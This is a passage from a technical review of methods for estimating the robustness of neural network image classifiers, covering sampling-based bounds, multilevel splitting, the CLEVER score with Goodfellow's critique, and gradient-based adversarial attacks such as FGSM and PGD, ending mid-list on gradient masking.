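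Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, ran this kind of experiment while developing a verifier for image classifiers. They had planned to use sampled ranges to check how tight the verifier's bounds were inside the network. They tested this on a single linear layer with 784 inputs and four outputs, drawing a million random points with ε set to 0.1. The sampled ranges were clearly narrower than the exact ones, which they found by convex optimisation, using two equivalent forms of the problem that gave the same answer. With three inputs instead of 784, the sampled and exact ranges coincided. This agrees with the sum example, where a million samples typically come within about 1% of the maximum when there are three inputs.

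Bai and colleagues explain the failure by the number of corners of the input cube, which is 2^784, or about 10^236. But the worst corner of a linear layer is easy to find by moving each input in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Their experiment therefore shows a weakness of random search on a problem that can be solved with a single gradient. It also shows why sampled ranges are a poor standard for judging a verifier, because even a perfect bound looks loose if the sampled range is too narrow.

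### Turning samples into a worst-case bound

Samples can give an upper bound on V if two further conditions hold. The first is a known number K that is at least as large as the local Lipschitz constant L. The second is that the points cover the ball, meaning that every point of the ball lies within some distance h of an evaluated point. The output at any point then differs from the output at the nearest evaluated point by at most K·h, so

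V_N ≤ V ≤ V_N + K·h

An upper bound on C would not be enough here, because the argument compares two points that may both lie away from x0.

In the running example, we can divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid and evaluate f at the centre of each cell. Every point lies within 0.1 of a centre in the max norm, and the largest output at a centre is 0.9. The upper bound K = 2 gives V ≤ 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1. The exact value K = 1 gives V ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

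Halving the width of the cells halves h but multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. With two inputs, the number quadruples. With 784 inputs, the first halving requires 2^784 cells. Random points do not avoid this growth, because they must also come within h of every point in the ball.

Dölz and colleagues prove a related result that does not require a Lipschitz constant. Let ω(t), the modulus of continuity, be the largest output change between any two points at most t apart. The estimate of ω(t) is the largest change between sampled points at most t apart. If every point of the region lies within r/2 of a sample, and r is no larger than t, the estimate is too low by at most 3ω(r). It therefore converges to ω(t) as the samples become denser. However, calculating a numerical error bound requires a bound on ω(r), which is the same unknown quantity at a smaller scale.

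### Sampling gradients

To estimate L, sampling gradients is usually better than sampling pairs of points. L is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball, so the norm at any smooth point there is a lower bound on L. A random point almost never lies exactly on a kink, so backpropagation returns a valid gradient. In the sum example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first sample gives the exact answer, L = 784.

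In a ReLU network, a sample anywhere in the steepest linear region gives the exact value of L, so the number of samples needed depends on how much of the ball that region fills. The function h from the first section is steep on 10% of its interval, so 44 random samples have a more than 99% chance of including a point in the steep part. In the network that Jordan and Dimakis built from a graph, the steepest gradients occur only close to certain corners, where random points almost never land.

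*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compares uniform sampling with an adaptive method that divides the input region into boxes. The method scores each box by the largest gradient norm found there plus a bonus, which is larger for boxes with few samples and for boxes where the norms vary widely. Each new sample comes from the box with the highest score. From time to time, the method cuts a promising box in half along its longest side.

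They tested both methods on small networks trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and computed the exact constant with LipMIP where it finished in time. They ran each method five times and reported the best result:

| Hidden layers | Samples | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling | LipMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.08 | 77.09 |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.02 | 79.25 |
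| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 277.22 | 290.13 | 349.67 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 94.15 | 94.15 | no exact value within 300 s |

On the two smallest networks, the sampled values are within 0.3% of the exact constant. On the network with two layers of 20 neurons, uniform sampling underestimates it by 20.7% and adaptive sampling by 17.0%. Sampling was also slower on that network, taking 12 seconds when uniform and 45 when adaptive, compared with 6 for LipMIP. Adaptive sampling probably improves little on uniform sampling because it can divide only a few of the 784 coordinates. If it cuts a box each time the number of samples doubles, as in another of their experiments, 150,000 samples allow about 17 cuts.

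On the deepest network, sampling gave a value of 94 for the Lipschitz constant, and LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, gave an upper bound of 429. The constant can lie anywhere between the two. Nazarov and colleagues call the upper bound very loose because it is 356% above the sampled value, but the sampled value may instead be far below the constant. The two sampling methods agree, but this doesn't show which bound is loose, since both can miss the same small regions.

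Sampling can be used on networks too large for exact methods. In a test on untrained networks with a 60-second limit, adaptive sampling with 50,000 samples could handle 11 hidden layers of 64 neurons, while the exact method LipMIP could handle three. Sampling gives only a lower bound, however, and the CLEVER score tries to estimate the true value by fitting a distribution to the sampled gradients.

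### How often the class changes

Sampling is better suited to average-case questions. Let p be the probability that a random perturbation changes the predicted class, which is one minus the average-case robustness. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed this failure probability as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses their definition. In the two-class version of the running example, p is 1 − 9/16 = 7/16.

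The simplest estimate of p is the share of samples on which the class changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38,005 samples put this estimate within 0.01 of p with 99.9% confidence, however many inputs there are. If the class changes on none of 6,905 samples, the earlier formula shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 0.001.

These results involve two tolerances, one for the share of failures and one for the chance that the test is wrong. Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that a probability about a probability is hard to interpret, and that each tolerance needs its own justification. The objection is fair, but no finite number of random samples can remove the second tolerance.

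Measuring rare failures this way requires many samples. Estimating a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p samples, so a probability of one in a million requires about 100 million network evaluations.

Webb and colleagues reduce this cost with adaptive multilevel splitting, which divides one rare event into a series of common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces multilevel splitting to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and notes its use for estimating how often self-driving policies fail. For a classifier, the method works as follows:

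1. Draw N points from the ball and sort them by their smallest margin.
2. Keep the 10% of points that are closest to changing class. The largest margin among them becomes the first level, and the first factor is 0.1.
3. Copy the surviving points at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the current level. The copies spread out over the part of the ball below that level.
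5. Repeat from the sorting step. Once at least 10% of the points have changed class, use their actual share as the last factor and stop.

The estimate of p is the product of the factors. Suppose the rival's constant score in the running example is 0.999, so the class changes on about 0.2% of the square. The first level keeps the points where max(|x1|, |x2|) is at least 0.949, and the second keeps those where it is at least 0.995. About 20% of the points beyond the second level have changed class, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

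The number of evaluations grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the failure probability. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per point, each level takes about 10 million evaluations. A failure probability of 10^−12 needs 12 levels, or 120 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need about 10^14 for a relative standard error of 10%.

If the class never changes in the ball, the levels keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report p = 0.

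One test compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling. The two methods also agreed on an image classifier with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

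A non-zero estimate comes with inputs that change the class, so it disproves robustness. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence of robustness. The method gives unbiased estimates only if the copies spread perfectly at each level, and in practice they can miss a separate pocket of failures. An estimate of zero also doesn't rule out failures rarer than the method's minimum probability, which Webb and colleagues set to e^−250, or about 10^−109, in one experiment on handwritten digits. In a 784-dimensional max-norm ball, a region with that share of the volume can still contain a cube with sides 72% as long as the ball's. They acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

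### Estimates that assume a shape

Other methods estimate p from far fewer samples by assuming a distribution for the margin. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) fits a normal distribution to the sampled margins and computes the probability of a margin below zero. If the average margin is five standard deviations above zero, the fitted curve gives a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, even if none of the samples failed. This figure depends entirely on the far tail of the curve, where there are no samples, so a small pocket of failures would not affect the fit.

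Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, use a similar normal approximation and average the results over many images. They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with ε = 0.04. They measured how often the confidence score changed by less than 0.07, which gave 99.91% for aeroplanes and 99.52% for cats and ships. They conclude that aeroplanes are the most robust class. However, their error analysis allows an error of 5 percentage points, over ten times the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so the results do not support a ranking.

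Han and colleagues derive formulas for average-case robustness under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to each input. If there are two classes and the margin m is linear, the probability that the class stays the same is exactly

Φ( m(x0) / (σ·‖∇m‖) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and the norm is Euclidean. With more classes, one perturbation can cross several class boundaries at once. Adding up the separate probabilities would count it more than once, so they use a multivariate normal distribution that takes into account the angles between the boundaries.

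For a real network, the Taylor estimator applies the formula to the margins and gradients at x0. The MMSE estimator first averages the margins and gradients over several noisy copies of the input, which gives a better linear approximation over a wider neighbourhood. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, plain sampling with 10,000 points per image took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The Taylor estimator took 2 seconds, and MMSE with five noisy copies took 6 seconds. Both estimators were more accurate for small σ, and MMSE was also more accurate for networks trained to be robust, which tend to be closer to linear. Because the reference values came from 10,000 samples, the comparison cannot test the formulas' accuracy for failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

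These formulas can overestimate robustness, as the running example shows. Let the rival's score be 3/4 and σ = 0.5. The class stays the same if both inputs remain between −0.75 and 0.75, which has a probability of 75%. At the origin, PyTorch returns a gradient of length 1, so the Taylor estimator gives Φ(1.5), or 93%, because it accounts for only one of the four sides on which the class changes. MMSE does worse with many noisy copies because the gradients on opposite sides cancel, so their average tends to zero and the estimate tends to 100%. Such perfect symmetry is unlikely at a real image, but the formulas still give only estimates, not bounds.

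Verification can give actual bounds on p. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divide the input space into regions and identify those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe regions is an upper bound. Subdividing the undecided regions narrows the range. *BaB-prob* (2025) also divides the problem into cases, to decide whether the class stays the same under Gaussian noise with at least a required probability, such as 95%. It estimates each case's probability by sampling, so its answer holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

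## Extrapolating from sampled gradients: the CLEVER score

The largest gradient norm in a sample is a lower bound on L, so dividing the margin by it can give a radius that is too large. Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to correct this by estimating how far the sampled norms fall short of the true maximum. They presented it as a measure that works on large image classifiers and does not depend on any particular attack.

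### Why gradients rather than output differences

Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory in 1996 to estimate Lipschitz constants for functions of one variable, by sampling slopes between pairs of points. For functions of many variables, slopes between random pairs are usually far too small, because each slope measures change only along the line joining the two points, whereas the dual norm of a gradient gives the slope in the steepest direction.

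Suppose the margin is linear and distances are Euclidean. The slope between two random points is then L times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the points. With d inputs, this cosine is typically about 1/√d. Photographs from ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, usually enter a network as 150,528 numbers, so a typical pair of points gives about 1/388 of L, while a single gradient gives L exactly. Gradients keep this advantage as long as they change slowly across the ball. If the function changes only in jumps, the gradients between the jumps are zero, but the slope between two distant points still reflects the jumps.

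Weng and colleagues tested sampled slopes and sampled gradients on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with a randomly chosen rival class. The average estimated safe distance was 2.50 with slopes and 0.15 with gradients. An attack changed the class at an average distance of 0.37, so the slope estimate was too high.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a rival class j, a norm and a radius R.
2. Draw N_s points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x0. At each point, use backpropagation to compute the dual norm of the gradient of the margin m_j.
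3. Keep the largest of these norms. Repeat with new points until there are N_b batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. The upper endpoint a of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L.
5. Report m_j(x0)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

This is the targeted score. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes, which takes 999 runs for a network with 1,000 classes. The notes to the published code, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*, suggest using the targeted score for the runner-up class as a rough substitute.

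In the running example, the gradient norm is 1 at every smooth point, so every batch maximum is 1 and there is no curve to fit. Using 1 as the endpoint gives the exact answer, 3/4, when the rival's score is 3/4.

### The theorem and its premises

Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of M_n approaches a limit that is not concentrated on a single value. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem then says that the limit belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint. Its cumulative distribution function is

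G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

where a is the endpoint, b sets the spread and c sets the shape.

For example, if gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the maximum of 1,024 draws would average about 0.01 below 10. Such maxima closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 10 and c = 1, so the fit can recover the endpoint from how they cluster below it.

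The algorithm chooses the sample points itself, so it can draw them independently. The gradients of an ordinary network are bounded on a ball, so their maximum is finite. A finite maximum is not enough to justify fitting a reverse Weibull distribution, although Weng and colleagues give it as their reason. Some bounded distributions become so thin near their maximum that the limit is Gumbel.

A bigger problem for ReLU networks is that a suitable limit may not exist. Weng and colleagues proved that, with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. The regions where it is largest fill a positive share of the ball, so once the batches are large enough, the maximum in nearly every batch is exactly L. The distribution of these maxima then converges to a single value, a case the theorem excludes. A reverse Weibull curve can still fit well at moderate batch sizes, but only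 as an approximation.

The batches must also be large enough to include points where the function is steep. Suppose the gradient norms are spread evenly between 0 and 10, except on one billionth of the ball, where they equal 1,000. A run with 512,000 samples misses this region with probability 99.95%, in which case the fit gives an endpoint near 10.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted distributions. At the 5% significance level, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull curve for at least 93% of images in every setting, and for nearly 100% in most. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test is too lenient when the same data have already set the curve's parameters. The test also checks the shape of the observed maxima, whereas the estimate of L depends on what lies above them, so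 the example with the hidden region would pass too.

### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues tested four networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They sampled 500 batches of 1,024 points within a radius of 5, which gives 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. They compared the scores with two attacks that look for a nearby input of the rival class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the perturbation, and I-FGSM takes repeated steps along the signs of the gradient. Both attacks succeeded on every image. The averages below are Euclidean distances over 500 images for the small networks and 100 for the ImageNet networks, minus any misclassified images.

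| Network | CW, random class | CLEVER, random class | CW, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, seven layers, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
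| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

The average score is below the attack distance in most rows, as a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion should be, but above it in four of the 16 comparisons. It must be too high in those four, because the attack distance is a proved upper bound on the minimum distortion. For individual images, the Euclidean score exceeded the CW distance in 15% to 25% of cases on Inception-v3, depending on the rival class, and in at most 4% on the other two ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

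They also take a small gap between score and attack as a sign that the attack is nearly optimal, and a large gap as a hint that a better attack may exist. Both inferences require an accurate score. In the max norm, ResNet-50 scored 0.002 against a random class, while I-FGSM needed a distortion of 0.012. A stronger attack might close this gap, but the gap may also exist because the margin falls more slowly than its steepest gradient would imply.

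Another difficulty is that the samples lie much farther from x0 than the adversarial examples do. In a 3,072-dimensional Euclidean ball of radius 5, practically every uniform sample is more than 4.9 from the centre, whereas the CW attack on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network changed the class at average distances below 0.9. The sampled gradients therefore come from much noisier images, and the algorithm does not check that the network behaves similarly closer to x0.

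One batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3, so 500 batches take 24 to 74 minutes for each image and rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually give nearly the same score. This shows that the fit is stable, but adding batches of the same size does not test whether each batch is large enough. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the score rose with more batches, so the estimate of L fell, whereas a sampled maximum cannot fall as samples are added.

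### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that the score fails in the same way as attacks do when a network's gradients are uninformative. His argument starts with an ordinary, vulnerable network g and a staircase function that rounds each input up to the next of c levels per unit:

h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c

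With c = 255, this only reduces the inputs' precision to roughly that of a standard image file, so g(h(x)) is about as vulnerable as g. But h is flat between its jumps, so every random sample has a zero gradient and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

The running example shows this effect when c = 10 and the rival score is 3/4. All sampled gradients are zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score is R = 1, the largest value allowed. But the class changes just beyond a distance of 0.7, and it differs from the class at the origin on 7/16 of the square. Sampling a few outputs would probably reveal the change in class.

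Goodfellow anticipates the reply that CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, which cannot jump. He replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The new function is Lipschitz continuous, and a random input lands on a ramp with probability δ. In the running example with δ = 10^−9, the chance that any of 512,000 samples has a non-zero gradient is at most about 0.1%. The true L is now 10^9, so dividing the margin by L would give a tiny but valid radius, but CLEVER still returns 1.

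With more inputs, each sample has more chances to hit a ramp. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, δ would have to be about 6 × 10^−12 to keep the chance of a hit in 512,000 samples near 1%. The argument still holds because we can make the ramps as narrow as necessary.

Goodfellow also points out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so every computed function that is not constant changes in small jumps and does not strictly satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Rounding can also erase gradients. For example, the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rounds to exactly 1 at z = 20 in 32-bit arithmetic, and software that computes its slope as s(1 − s), where s is the output, then returns zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust network from one whose gradients have vanished.

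### The reply and what it repairs

The code notes in huanzhang12's *CLEVER* reject these comments as "not applicable". Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a fuller answer in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They say the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies each layer's derivative formula and does not depend on tiny differences between rounded outputs. They add that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that random perturbations often move the input out of a small region with misleading gradients.

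Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) handles a known staircase function h. The input passes through h as usual, but backpropagation treats h as if it left the input unchanged. This gives the gradient of g at h(x) instead of zero.

They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, using two transformations that hide gradients: cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Across all three choices of rival class, the scores fell by 19% to 28%, so the transformations did not make the network look more robust.

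The reply answers the claim about rounded outputs, since automatic differentiation does not treat every computed function as a staircase. It also provides a remedy for a gradient-hiding layer if the user knows about the layer and the layer barely changes the input. It does not address the ramps, which are ordinary piecewise linear functions that ReLU neurons can build inside a network. Backpropagation correctly returns zero gradients on them, so the user has no sign that BPDA is needed. Using the raw class scores does not prevent saturation in earlier layers either.

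Even where BPDA applies, the result describes g rather than the network with the staircase. In the running example with c = 10, BPDA restores gradients of norm 1 and the score becomes 3/4. This is much better than 1 but still exceeds the true distance of 0.7, because rounding up can carry an input across the boundary early.

Weng and colleagues also derived a second-order score for twice-differentiable networks. Let b be the dual norm of the margin's gradient at x0, and let A be the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

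m(x0 + δ) ≥ m(x0) − b·‖δ‖ − (A/2)·‖δ‖²

where δ is now the perturbation. The right-hand side reaches zero at

‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2A·m(x0)))/A

and the smaller of this value and R is a certified radius if A is correct. The gradient at x0 is known, so only the curvature A needs sampling and extrapolation. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, the average second-order score was slightly higher than the original against the runner-up class (0.026 against 0.024) and lower against a random class (0.036 against 0.049). The method does not suit ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so sampling would miss all the bending at the kinks.

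### An estimate that can err in either direction

A maximum-likelihood estimate of the endpoint cannot be below the largest observed gradient, but it can be above or below L, as it was in the tests by Jordan and Dimakis. The resulting radius is guaranteed to be safe only if the estimate is at least L.

Some work in robotics adds a safety margin to the estimate. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) fits a reverse Weibull distribution to sampled slopes and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's endpoint. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) does the same for several constants, and *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) combines a confidence bound with a goodness-of-fit test. The interval accounts for the limited number of maxima, but its confidence level assumes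 that the reverse Weibull distribution is correct, so it does not protect against a steep region that no sample reached.

The older slope version is still useful when there is no network to differentiate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends it for estimating the Lipschitz constant of an unknown system from a fixed dataset.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

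The documentation for *art.metrics*, part of the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, still lists both the targeted and untargeted scores. It gives the default size of the pool of random points as ten times the batch size. If 500 batches are drawn from this pool, each point is used about 50 times, so the batch maxima are no longer independent.

Recent papers disagree about what the score provides. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues describe it as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents an exact method for computing L, also classes it as a heuristic. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists it among efforts to find tighter upper bounds on L, though the score does not provide one. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) calls it "reliable and well-established" and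 uses the same local geometry to predict how hard an input will be to attack. Such a prediction can be helpful without being a bound.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses CLEVER as one of several comparison measures for image classifiers, with a Euclidean radius of 0.1. This caps the scores at 0.1, so they can't be compared with scores computed using the original radius of 5. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the name "CLEVER score" for a different quantity, the average pairwise distance between 100 samples from a class, which is calculated without a margin or a gradient.

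## Searching for the worst input with adversarial attacks

CLEVER uses only the size of each sampled gradient. An adversarial attack also uses the gradient's direction to move the input towards points where the output is worse. Researchers developed attacks to fool classifiers, but an attack is also a general method for maximising a quantity over the perturbation ball. Depending on the quantity, it can estimate V, C, L or the minimum adversarial distortion.

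### One step along the signs of the gradient

Let J(x) be the quantity to maximise. Close to x0, J(x0 + δ) is about J(x0) + ∇J(x0)·δ. In a max-norm ball, this expression is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its rate's sign:

x = x0 + ε·sign(∇J(x0))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method. It used the classification loss as J, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The attack needs only one gradient. It is exact for linear functions, so it finds the maximum of the 784-input sum in one step. It is also exact for logistic regression, which classifies by a single weighted sum. A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens misclassified 1.6% of images before the attack and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25,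 where pixels range from 0 to 1.

For deeper networks the step is an approximation, but it works well. At the same ε, it caused a maxout network, a piecewise linear relative of ReLU networks, to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Training on these adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely produce a damaging input.

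In the running example, the attack's result depends on the slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero. With the usual value of 0, both neurons contribute nothing to the gradient at the origin, which is (−1, 0). One step of size 1 leads to (−1, 0), where f reaches its true maximum of 1. With a slope of 1, the gradient is (1, 0) and the step also reaches a maximum. With a slope of 1/2, the gradient is (0, 0) and the attack does not move.

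*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee that following the gradient changes the class. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, the output at x0 is at most a, and the gradient there has length at least G. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most G/3 within a distance of 2a/G. Moving downhill over that distance then lowers the output by at least (2a/G)·(2G/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the class changes. The paper proves that these conditions hold with high probability for a fixed convolutional architecture, and that a single step is enough. The conditions fail for networks whose gradients vanish or change abruptly.

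### Smaller steps, projection and restarts

A full-size step can overshoot. Consider the following function on the interval from −1 to 1, with centre 0 and ε = 1:

q(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) − x/2

The function q(x) falls linearly from 0.5 at x = −1 to −0.25 at x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. If the margin is 0.2 + q(x), the class changes only between x = 0.4 and x = 0.52. To lower the margin, the one-step attack moves from x = 0 to x = 1, but this raises the margin from 0.2 to 1.2. Two steps of 0.25 reach x = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05 and the attack succeeds.

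Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps:

1. Start at x0 or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of J and move every input by a step size α in the direction of its rate's sign.
3. If the new point is outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point of the ball. In the max norm, this means clipping each input to within ε of its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and keep the best point found.
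5. Restart from other random points, and keep the best result overall.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each update is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α·sign(∇J(x^(t))) )

For images, the attack also clips each pixel to its valid range. In a Euclidean ball, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

A search whose step size α is too large jumps over narrow peaks, while one whose step size is too small may never reach them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setting of 20 steps with α = 0.25ε and three random starts. Twenty steps of this size can cover a total distance of 5ε, which is 2.5 times the width of the ball.

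Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the losses there were very similar and had no outliers. They conjectured that other methods that use only gradients would not find much better maxima.

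They acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may still exist. For 100,000 restarts on one image, the sampling formula gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.007% of starting points lead to a higher loss than the highest one found. In 784 dimensions, that share of the ball can still contain a cube with sides 98% as long as the ball's.

### Choosing what to maximise

The same search can estimate different quantities if J changes:

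| Quantity | What the search looks for | What a point found proves |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness on the ball | The highest loss or the lowest margin | A negative margin shows that the class can change |
| V | The largest output change from f(x0) | V is at least this change |
| C | The largest ratio of output change to distance from x0 | C is at least this ratio |
| L | The largest ratio over pairs of points, or the largest gradient norm | L is at least this value |
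| Minimum adversarial distortion | The nearest input with a different class | The distortion is at most this distance |

An attack tuned for misclassification can badly underestimate V. For the function q, the attack on the margin stops near x = 0.5, where the output has changed by 0.25. The largest change is 1, at the right end of the interval, where the network is more confident in its original class. Estimating V therefore requires two searches, one for the highest output and one for the lowest.

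Searching for L is harder. The gradient norm of a ReLU network is constant on each linear region, so its own gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. The ratio |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ does have useful gradients if both points can move. Without such a search, pairs of points give weak lower bounds. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared both lower bounds on the training data of a small network. After 50,000 epochs, the largest gradient norm was 19.4, while the largest ratio over pairs of training points was 8.8.

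To estimate the minimum adversarial distortion, one can run PGD on balls of different sizes and keep the smallest successful perturbation. Other attacks, such as FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), minimise the distance directly. FAB repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for a nearby point across it.

### What a success and a failure prove

A successful attack is easy to check by evaluating the network at the point found and confirming that the point lies in the ball. The attack gives a lower bound on V, C or L, or an upper bound on the safe radius, and this bound is valid even if the search was poor. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, therefore class adversarial testing as a source of upper bounds on robustness and formal verification as a source of lower bounds.

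A failed attack does not rule out adversarial examples at points it did not visit. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly even under attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true share, because a better attack might succeed on more images. A proven lower bound can show how close the figure is to the true share. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured a robust accuracy of 93.96% for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A verifier had already proved that the true share was at least 93.32%, so at most 0.64% of the images were still undecided.

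### Why a search fails

One cause of failure is a local maximum. When PGD maximises q from x = 0, it moves left to x = −1 and stays there, where q = 0.5, half the true maximum. It reaches the true maximum of 1 only from starting points to the right of 0.5, which make up a quarter of the interval. With ten random starts, PGD finds it with a probability of about 94%.

Flat regions also stop the search. The function h from the first section has zero gradient within 0.9 of the centre, so PGD started at the centre never moves. Here too, restarts help only if one lands on the steep part.

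The loss itself can also be flat where the scores are not. The usual loss is the cross-entropy −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class c. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_c)·∇f_c + Σ p_j·∇f_j

where the sum runs over the other classes. If the network is very confident, 1 − p_c and every p_j are close to zero, and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any prediction. It also multiplies V and L for the scores by 1,000 but leaves the minimum adversarial distortion unchanged.

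Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while an attack on a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant also made PGD much more effective.

These are cases of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes it. They describe three causes and a remedy for each:

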